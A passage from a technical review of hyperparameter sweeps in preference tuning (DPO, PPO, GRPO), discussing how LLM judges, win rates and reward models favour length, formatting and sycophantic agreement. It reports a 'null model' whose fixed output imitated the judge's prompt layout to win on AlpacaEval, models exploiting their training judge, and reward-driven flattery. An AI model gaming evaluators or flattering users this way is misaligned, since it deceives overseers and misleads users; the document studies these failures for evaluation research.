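If the judge is right 70% of the time, a true win rate of 60% becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. A true win rate of 50% stays at 50%, so the better configuration still comes out ahead on average, but its lead shrinks from ten points to four. To detect the lead as reliably as with a perfect judge, the developer needs about six times as many prompts (1 / 0.4² = 6.25).

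In practice, a judge's errors probably do depend on the answers. Under the formula, a judge that is right 70% of the time can produce a win rate above 70% only by chance. Google's comparison of seventeen methods used a judge with about that accuracy and measured a win rate of 75% for GRPO. With 200 prompts, the excess is only about one and a half standard errors, so it may be luck. The judge may instead have been more accurate when one answer was clearly better, or have favored something the training had taught the model to do.

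Errors of that last kind can reverse a ranking. A configuration might answer one prompt in five in a confident tone that the judge always picks, though people would prefer those answers only 40% of the time. On the other prompts, people would prefer its answers half the time, and the judge makes random errors as before, which leave the measured rate at 50%. Overall, people would prefer its answers 48% of the time, but its measured win rate would be 60%. It would therefore beat the configuration with a true win rate of 60% and a measured one of 54%, however many prompts the developer used.

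Small test sets add to the uncertainty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares a new training method with PPO at several values of β, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. For each value and task, the judge compared answers to 32 prompts in both orders, giving 64 verdicts. The published intervals are wide, even at only 80% coverage. For a win rate of 60%, an 80% interval extends about eight points either way if all 64 verdicts are independent, and about eleven if the second reading of each pair adds no information.

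The new method won at every β on both tasks, although the two methods had earned similar rewards. The wins within each task are not independent, because the prompts were the same at every β and an unusual set would have affected every result. The comparisons also do not show which β is best, since the judge never compared one value with another.

### Judges that can be fooled

A judge can also give high marks to text that doesn't answer the prompt. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that returned the same text for every prompt. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which caused the judge to misidentify which answer it was reading. The model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with a GPT-4 judge.

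An ordinary DPO sweep is unlikely to produce such text, because DPO trains on stored pairs and the judge is used only to choose among the finished models. The risk is greater when the judge also supplies the training signal, as it did for the Llama models that learned to exploit their training judge regardless of the KL penalty.

In 2025, Dawei Li and colleagues described "preference leakage", in which a judge favours models trained on data from the judge or a closely related model. This bias could affect a sweep even though every candidate has the same origin, because the configuration that had moved furthest towards the judge's style would gain most.

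Mahadik and colleagues' main experiment was open to this kind of leakage. Its preference pairs came from the makers of Olmo 3, who took many of the chosen answers from a large Qwen3 model, and the main judge was also a Qwen3 model. A Gemma judge agreed closely with it, which suggests that leakage did not determine the rankings for models above 0.6 billion parameters. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments, GPT-4's ratings shaped the training pairs and GPT models judged the results. Their mathematics tests are therefore a useful check on the comparison between methods, but they don't test the choice of β for chat.

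### Temperature at evaluation

The temperature at which the finished model writes its test answers can also change its win rate. On AlpacaEval, SimPO's developers used 0.7 for one group of Mistral models, 0.5 for another and 0.9 for Llama 3. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 0.9 on AlpacaEval and 0 on Arena-Hard. Mahadik and colleagues used 0 on both, and 0.6 for the Elo rating. Win rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark with the same judge.

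Trying another temperature requires no training, so a developer can easily test several and report the best, which further inflates the winner's score.

The temperature may also affect which β wins. In theory, a smaller β concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers, which should make its output less random, so a high temperature should harm it less. The winning β might then be smaller when a sweep is evaluated at 0.9 than at 0. Gorbatovski and colleagues, Mahadik and colleagues, and Ahrabian and colleagues each fixed the temperature for a given test, so their results don't show whether this happens. A developer could find out by scoring the same finished models at both temperatures.

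## Answer length in sweeps that recorded it

Researchers have measured answer length better than any other side effect of preference tuning. A program can count words, whereas measuring flattery or vagueness requires a definition and a grader. The proxies also have a known length bias, since human raters, reward models and judges have all tended to favour longer answers.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared the winning and losing answers in several preference datasets. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, the winners averaged 192 words and the losers 160. In about 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. The winners were 20% longer when people chose and 36% longer when GPT-4 did, although the two datasets also differed in their prompts and models.

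### A grid of settings compared at equal length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing how a sweep affects answer length. The team tuned Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using PPO and a reward model trained on human preferences. Their grid had up to 324 combinations of five settings, though they did not finish every run at the lowest β. They prioritized three checkpoints per run: step 500, step 702 (the last), and the one with the highest reward on held-out prompts. GPT-4 compared each checkpoint's answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders.

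The researchers reported a "win score", which is 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts. It is twice as far from 50 as an ordinary win rate, so a win rate of 62.5% becomes a win score of 75.

They plotted every score against average answer length and looked at the best score at each length, known as the Pareto front, instead of keeping the checkpoint with the highest score. By this standard, a setting helps only if it raises the score without making answers longer.

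| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Larger β | Curbed the growth in length but lowered the score. With a cap on rewards, β made little difference near the starting length. |
| Tighter PPO clipping | Raised the front by about 2.5 points without a cap on rewards. With a cap, limits of 10% and 40% both did better than 20%. |
| More answers collected between rounds of updates | Made long answers more likely and lowered the score near the starting length. |
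| A cap on rewards | Raised the score near the starting length if well chosen. A very low cap hindered learning in a related algorithm, ReMax. |
| A penalty per token | Raised the front, but less than a new reward model did. |

When PPO collects 256 answers and uses 32 per update, most updates learn from answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. The researchers had expected this to slow the exploitation of the reward model, but in the third result it made long answers more likely.

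The gain from tighter clipping is small. A 2.5-point rise in win score equals 1.25 points of ordinary win rate, and one model's win rate on 300 prompts has a standard error of up to three points. A front draws on many runs, which reduces the noise, but it consists of the best scores, which tend to be overestimates (the winner's curse). Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for tuning all the settings together.

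The result for β is the most relevant to choosing settings because, without a cap on rewards, a developer who ranked these runs by GPT-4's score alone would have tended to choose a smaller β and get longer answers.

The researchers' own remedy was a reward model that outputs two scores, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of the two to the preference pairs, while extra terms in the loss push the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. PPO then uses only the quality score, whose correlation with length was −0.03. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

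At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, PPO with this reward model had a higher front than PPO with the ordinary one, even though the search over settings for the ordinary one was larger and included reward caps and length penalties. Eight students also compared answers from models of similar average length, at three lengths and on 60 prompts each. They preferred the models trained on the quality score at all three lengths, by a margin that grew with length. This small study suggests that the gain was not just a quirk of GPT-4's judgments.

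### How much of the reward gain was length

A year earlier, in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks and grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in bands 20 tokens wide. If the average reward rises within a band, something other than length must have improved. The rest of the gain comes from answers moving into longer bands.

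The researchers also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model.

| Task | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
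| Answering questions from web sources | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is probably too low, because few answers to the web questions had similar lengths before and after training, which left few to compare within length bands. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.

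The simulated raters did not judge by length alone, even though the last column seems to suggest that they did. In another test, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% on the web questions and 52% in dialogue, although those answers were longer than the ones from length-only PPO. Training on length must have changed something else that the raters liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it led the model to write more descriptively.

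Singhal and colleagues also tried raising β from 0.04 to 0.12. On the web questions, answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120, the average reward fell from 0.25 to −0.06, and the shorter answers won only 45% of comparisons with those from standard PPO. The smaller β therefore scored better on both proxies, with answers almost twice as long. They had chosen their standard settings, including β = 0.04, by reward and simulated preference. On the other two tasks, the larger β lost by similar margins even though length hardly changed, so length can't fully explain why the smaller β scored better.

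### Length under DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) showed in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO lengthens answers too. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on Reddit summaries with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and answers were longer at smaller β. In the dialogue data, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76, but the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

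The researchers derived a version of DPO from an objective that also charges α for every token. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss gains the term

α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)

At the start of training, the rest of that quantity is zero. If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the new term is 0.5, as if the model already gave the chosen answer a 62% probability of being preferred. The pair then has about a quarter less influence on the first update, or about a quarter more if the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter.

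With this term, models trained at a small β wrote answers that were on average no longer than those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5. At this matched length, win rates judged by GPT-4 were close to 20% higher for dialogue and close to 15% higher for summaries. A small β had therefore improved answers in ways other than length, and a developer could keep those improvements without the extra words.

At the same β, the length term raised the win rate slightly for dialogue and lowered it slightly for summaries. Neither change was statistically significant, so the win rate alone would not have led a developer to the shorter model. The KL divergence would not have helped much either, because it was only weakly related to length.

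Length also affected which checkpoint looked best. In the dialogue run at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. The length-controlled run improved throughout two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO win rates peak early because the model first learns to write more, which GPT-4 favors, and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

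The reward implied by the DPO model had little or no correlation with length on stored preference pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on the model's own answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another variant of DPO that shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the judge's score instead of the training. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt x:

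P(model wins on x) = σ( θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γₓ )

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of d. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdict for this model. The last term allows for the difficulty of the prompt. Setting d to zero removes the length term:

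length-controlled win rate = average over prompts of σ( θ + ψ × γₓ )

Suppose a developer compares two configurations on a prompt where the difficulty term is zero. The concise one matches the baseline in length and has θ = 0, so it wins 50% of the time with or without the correction. The wordy one has θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%, before the correction and σ(−0.4), or 40%, after it. The developer would choose the wordy configuration by raw win rate and the concise one by length-controlled win rate.

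Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The models came from many developers and varied widely in quality, so the high correlation is only weak evidence that the score can rank 27 similar runs of one model. Since Arena voters chose longer answers too, agreement with them doesn't prove that the score is free of length bias.

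The correction made it harder to raise a model's win rate by asking it for longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The length-controlled rate still varied considerably for other models. Claude 2.1's was 18.2% when it was told to be concise and 30.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise reports that a single model's score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it was told to write.

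Very short answers can exploit the correction in the opposite direction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%. The corrected rate was 25.9%, which fell to 12.2% after they added a safeguard that limits φ.

The regression cannot separate length from quality when a model always writes much more than the baseline, because it needs some prompts on which the model's answer is relatively short. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this doubt about one of its own models, whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. The correction may be least reliable for the most aggressive configurations in a sweep, and the safeguard on φ may cause it to count some of their extra length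 as quality.

There is only indirect evidence of what happens when developers select by this score. When Dubois and colleagues recalculated a leaderboard from March 2024, one version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, and a DPO-tuned Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616, fell eight. A developer choosing among those models would therefore have got shorter answers. The score could change the choice among runs of one model in the same way, which may be why AlpacaEval disagreed with the other judged tests in Mahadik and colleagues' sweep on Llama 3.1 8B.

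### Newer proxies and formatting

The reward models and judges in these studies are now old. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four newer open reward models and three newer judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on answers that a language model had rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version laid out as a list 89.5% of the time. The judges' choices differed from the human majority's most often on length and vagueness. The reward models' choices differed from people's least often on lists, in roughly 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too.

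Some recent reward models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones, one short (about 171 words on average) and one padded to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or padded. An older model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A sweep that uses such a reward model could favour answers that are too short.

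Formatting can grow in the same way as length. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with a list 75.75% and the one with emojis 86.75%. In the Arena votes, people also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, but not emojis. Adding about 500 pairs of list examples, just 0.7% of a reward model's training data, raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

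When the researchers used several such reward models to label pairs for DPO, the tuned models used more bold text and lists than the model they started from. This happened even with a reward model whose training data contained neither. They used only one β, 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker penalty leads to more formatting. AlpacaEval's correction adjusts only for length, so most of any advantage from bold text would remain.

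A length penalty is also a setting, and it can have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each value. As the penalty rose, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170 and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have missed both effects. The researchers' explanation is that penalizing length discourages hedging, and reward models already favour confident answers.

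### Useful length and padding

Longer answers are sometimes better because they include something the reader needs, such as the steps of a calculation or an exception to a rule, so an increase in length during a sweep may reflect a real improvement. The length-controlled win rate can't show whether it does, because it estimates the win rate at equal length and so removes the credit for useful detail along with the credit for padding. Plotting scores against length shows which configuration is best at 230 tokens, but not whether 230-token answers are better than 180-token ones.

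A test needs some other evidence of quality to separate length from quality. Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems because a correct answer stays correct when someone pads it. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs long correct answers with short wrong ones, and short correct answers with long wrong ones. A judge that chooses by length alone gets half of these pairs wrong, whether it favors long or short answers.

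*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) quantifies this idea as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. The same difference can be calculated for a reward model, with human choices in place of right answers. Chen and colleagues' ordinary reward model agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs where people chose the longer answer and 39.3% where they chose the shorter one, a gap of 47.5 points. The version with separate quality and length scores still had a gap of 37 points, despite the near-zero correlation with length.

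The pairs in which people chose the shorter answer may have been harder. But the training also measured the correlation between length and score across many prompts at once, so longer answers to the same prompt may still have scored higher. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested an earlier length correction on five reward models. Across prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. When the corrected scores were used to pick the best of many answers, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two.

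Such tests are harder to build for open-ended requests, which have no answer key. People can instead vote on rewritten pairs, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, to show whether they want the extra words. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests have no well-defined right length and proposes stating a limit in the prompt. If a developer scored every configuration in a sweep under the same limit, none could win just by producing longer answers.

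## Flattery under different training signals and strengths

Sycophancy is harder to score than length because agreeing with the user is often right. A test has to show either that the user is mistaken or that the model's answer changes with what the user seems to want.

### How researchers measure it

The most common test is to challenge the assistant's answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked assistants factual questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted how often a correct answer became a wrong one. They also asked assistants to comment on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution that the user claimed to like or dislike. GPT-4 judged whether the comments were more positive than those given when the user stated no preference, and the researchers compared how often this happened for liked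 and disliked work. This measures how much the assistant tailors its praise to the user, so a model that praised every weak poem equally would score zero.

Other tests measure agreement with stated views. In one, the user describes their background and opinions and asks which of two positions the model supports, so agreeing half the time is neutral. Sharma and colleagues measure "answer sycophancy" as the change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer, and "mimicry sycophancy" as how often the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

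In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only "inappropriate agreement", where the model fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Their test has 3,298 messages, each with a note on whether the user's claim is valid. The language model that grades the answers matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. However, when three graders read the same answers to other prompts, one flagged 31% of them and another 42%. Comparisons between models scored by the same grader are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

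The wording of the challenge matters even more. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer. Before preference tuning, OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12.5% of the time when the user merely objected and 97.5% when the user named a wrong option.

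### When stronger optimization produces more agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which preference tuning raises sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. For the exact optimum of the standard objective,

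change in the chance of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the normalizing number from the formula for the ideal tuned model. Agreement becomes more likely exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the reference model almost never agrees with the false claim, p(1 − p) is close to zero and moderate optimization changes little.

At a large β, the comparison depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. At a small β, the few answers with the highest rewards largely determine both averages, so the effect can reverse direction as β falls.

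Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers earn 0, but one in ten is so persuasive that it earns 3. Agreement then falls from 50% to 45% at β = 2, but rises to 52% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 0.5. Best-of-n sampling shows the same pattern, with 23% agreement at n = 4 and 81% at n = 32. In both cases, the average reward rises as optimization gets stronger. A developer who tested only mild settings would conclude that this reward model discourages flattery. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite example, in which agreement first rises and then falls.

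They also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is to subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the example at β = 0.5, the correction is 0.86 points. They did not train a model with this correction, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims.

The formula also implies that if a reward model fits people's choices perfectly, the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer. Annotators could therefore choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction on average, if they preferred the correction by a wide enough margin in the rest.

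Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by having a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt, then scoring them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Some of that gap may reflect style, because the model wrote the two sets under different instructions. Still, the gap predicted how best-of-n would change sycophancy in answers from a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, so an average over all prompts can hide both changes.

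### Larger n and longer reinforcement learning

Sharma and colleagues had already found mixed effects in 2023. They first had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used a regression to predict people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

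The researchers then varied the strength of optimization against Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on those data. In best-of-n sampling from an earlier Claude model, with n up to 32, answer sycophancy and mimicry fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, mimicry and the tailoring of feedback rose. The formula allows mimicry to move in opposite directions under the same reward model, because m₁ and m₀ depend on the starting model's answers, but the two experiments also differed in their prompts and training method.

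Even where more optimization reduced sycophancy, some avoidable sycophancy remained. Sharma and colleagues built a second scorer by adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input, and the answers it selected were consistently less sycophantic. In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each of a set of common misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time. Choosing a truthful response whenever there was one would have lowered that to about 25%.

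*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that best-of-n sampling with another reward model, Starling-RM, did not increase the tailoring of feedback. It suggests that one reason may be that Starling-RM learned only from AI-generated preferences, without direct human bias. A larger n therefore doesn't reliably produce more flattery, and its effect has to be measured for each reward model.

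### Different data and rewards at fixed settings

Some of the newest evidence comes from studies that did not vary any settings. These studies can show where sycophancy comes from, but they offer only indirect evidence about which β or training length to choose.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophancy across the released checkpoints of three open models. The table shows each score in percent, before and after the preference stage. The social test counts answers that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

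| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandons a correct answer under pushback | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

The preference stage raised four of the nine scores by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points on the opinion test, when OLMo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning establish most of the sycophancy, because the supervised models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned models.

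That percentage is too high for the opinion test, where a score of 50% is neutral. Tülu 3's excess over 50% before preference tuning was 83% of its excess afterward. Other models that had already been preference-tuned wrote many of the example answers for the supervised stage, so that stage may also pass on the effects of their tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this.

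Blank and colleagues tested two of the same models and found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. Under simple objections, DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers from 12.5% to 31.6% and lowered Tülu 3's from 11.4% to 7.0%. Both changes are in the same direction as the pushback results in the table. The difference in size probably comes from the tests. Yang and colleagues used escalating rebuttals, some with citations, and the supervised OLMo 3 already gave in to 60.5% of them, which left less room for an increase. When Blank and colleagues' challenges named a wrong option, the rate was already 97.5% before DPO, so it could hardly rise, and it was 96.7% afterward.

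The preference data seem to explain why the two models moved in opposite directions. About half of OLMo 3's pairs took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. In response to simple objections, the larger model abandons correct answers 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 using the same settings but different pairs of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the original pairs reduced the trained model's rate from more than a third to 0.6%.

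Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem, because a judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. Yang and colleagues' analysis of training data may have missed the effect for a similar reason. They measured how strongly each example activated an internal pattern linked to agreement. The averages were similar for supervised and preference data, and there were far more supervised examples. But DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and the chosen answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three model families.

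Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the reward instead. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO 41 times, each for 1,000 steps with the same learning rate, group size and sampling temperature. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored every answer from 1 to 5, and only its grading instructions changed between runs. Twenty sets of instructions emphasized a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, twenty emphasized its opposite, and one was neutral. None mentioned sycophancy, though some came close, such as the social harmony instructions, which favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

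All 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement when emphasized than when suppressed. The average rate was 39.9% with emphasis, 36.9% with suppression, and 37.9% in the neutral run. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. With 20 values drawn at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others, so training against a judge does not in itself make a model more sycophantic.

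### More steps and lower β

The researchers also tested checkpoints saved during these runs and found that the gap between emphasized and suppressed instructions grew with training. It was 0.3 percentage points at step 10, 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. It was still growing when training ended, after the models had seen only about half as many prompts as the dataset contains. Longer training therefore strengthened whatever the judge rewarded, which for the suppressed values meant less agreement. The published settings list no β, so the experiment doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have slowed this.

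Blank and colleagues varied the amount of DPO training by using random subsets of the pairs written by the two Qwen3 models, with one pass through each subset.

| Preference pairs | Correct answers abandoned under simple objections |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (starting model) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Longer runs also used more varied data, so the table can't separate the effect of more steps from that of new examples. A developer deciding how much of a dataset to use needs only the combined effect. A pilot on 10,000 pairs would have shown almost no increase.

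There is much less evidence on β, and none of these studies varied it alone. The nearest comparison is another experiment by Blank and colleagues, who trained 24 models on 25,000-pair subsets with a low β and a high learning rate, and two models with OLMo 3's usual settings. Those two were both more sycophantic than any of the 24, which is the reverse of what we would expect if lower β always meant more flattery. But the 24 models were trained on answers cut to 20 tokens, which could easily explain the difference.

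### What a reward score or win rate would show

If the training reward favours agreement, a developer who ranks runs by that reward won't detect the problem, because added agreement raises the score. A win rate from a separate judge or human votes could in principle reveal it, so it matters how strongly people penalize inappropriate agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers from three sets of human comparisons for inappropriate agreement. When only one answer in a pair showed it, people chose that answer about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in Anthropic's data and 50% in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The preference for agreement was stronger when Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those cases, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In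 Community Alignment, the preferred answer was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

If a change of settings made a model agree inappropriately on three more prompts in every hundred, and nothing else changed, votes like those in the first two datasets would raise its win rate by roughly 0.2 points. Twenty more such prompts in every hundred would raise it by roughly 1 to 1.6 points. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points, so neither increase would be noticeable, and both would count in the model's favour. A language-model judge might be stricter or more lenient than these voters.

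Mahadik and colleagues' sweep, which also used preference data from the makers of OLMo 3, shows how easily selection can miss sycophancy. None of their eleven tests measured whether a model gave in to pushback, so the winning settings may or may not have been the more sycophantic ones.

A direct test is much more sensitive. With 200 questions and one objection to each, the increase from 12.5% to 31.6% that Blank and colleagues measured in OLMo 3 would be nearly five standard errors. The test should also resemble how the product is used. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, more than twice the gap produced by 1,000 steps of training on opposing instructions. Developers who test only isolated questions may therefore underestimate how much a model will flatter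 users whose details it remembers.

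## What human raters say about models tuned on proxies

OpenAI ran an early direct test of whether people reject what a proxy selects, in a project that Huang and colleagues later rebuilt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO against a reward model with a range of β values. Paid labelers then compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written themselves.

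Labelers judged that light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, their preference for the summaries fell while the reward model kept predicting gains, and eventually its predictions correlated negatively with their choices. Three models trained with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the supervised model. The most heavily optimized model ended about 250 nats away. Its summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but they read like "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and most ended with a plea like "pls halp".

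Ranking these models by reward would have selected one that anyone could reject after reading a few of its summaries. A grid that stopped at β = 0.05, the value used for the final models, would have excluded it. The final models ended 14 to 18 nats from the starting model. Labelers preferred the larger final model's summaries to the authors' summaries about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length.

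The labelers' choices also show where the reward model went wrong on less extreme text. Some labelers edited summaries to improve them, and others compared the edited versions with the originals. When an edit lengthened a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher about 89% of the time, as often as people preferred it. When an edit shortened a summary, people preferred the improved version about three quarters of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about two thirds of the time.

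Tuning also made summaries harder to compare. The reward model agreed with labelers 70% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, and 62% of the time on pairs from the tuned model. But the labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to about 60%, so the drop in the reward model's agreement with them doesn't prove that it had become worse.

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, the kind of word-overlap measure that Google used in its sweep. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when optimizing any of the reward models. A learned proxy can fail badly, but here the reward models were still better guides than ROUGE.

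### Simulated raters and the missing decline

Human ratings are expensive, so Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether language models could replace the raters. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they ran training and evaluation twice, once with a small pool of crowdworkers choosing the preferred answers for training and later judging the finished models, and once with thirteen simulated raters doing both jobs. The simulated raters were OpenAI models with various prompts, and the researchers randomly reversed a quarter of their training verdicts to imitate human inconsistency.

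The table shows win rates on 805 instructions against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For PPO and best-of-n, the columns show different models, each trained on verdicts from the same kind of rater that later judged it.

| Model | Win rate with simulated raters | Win rate with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, told to keep its answers short | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
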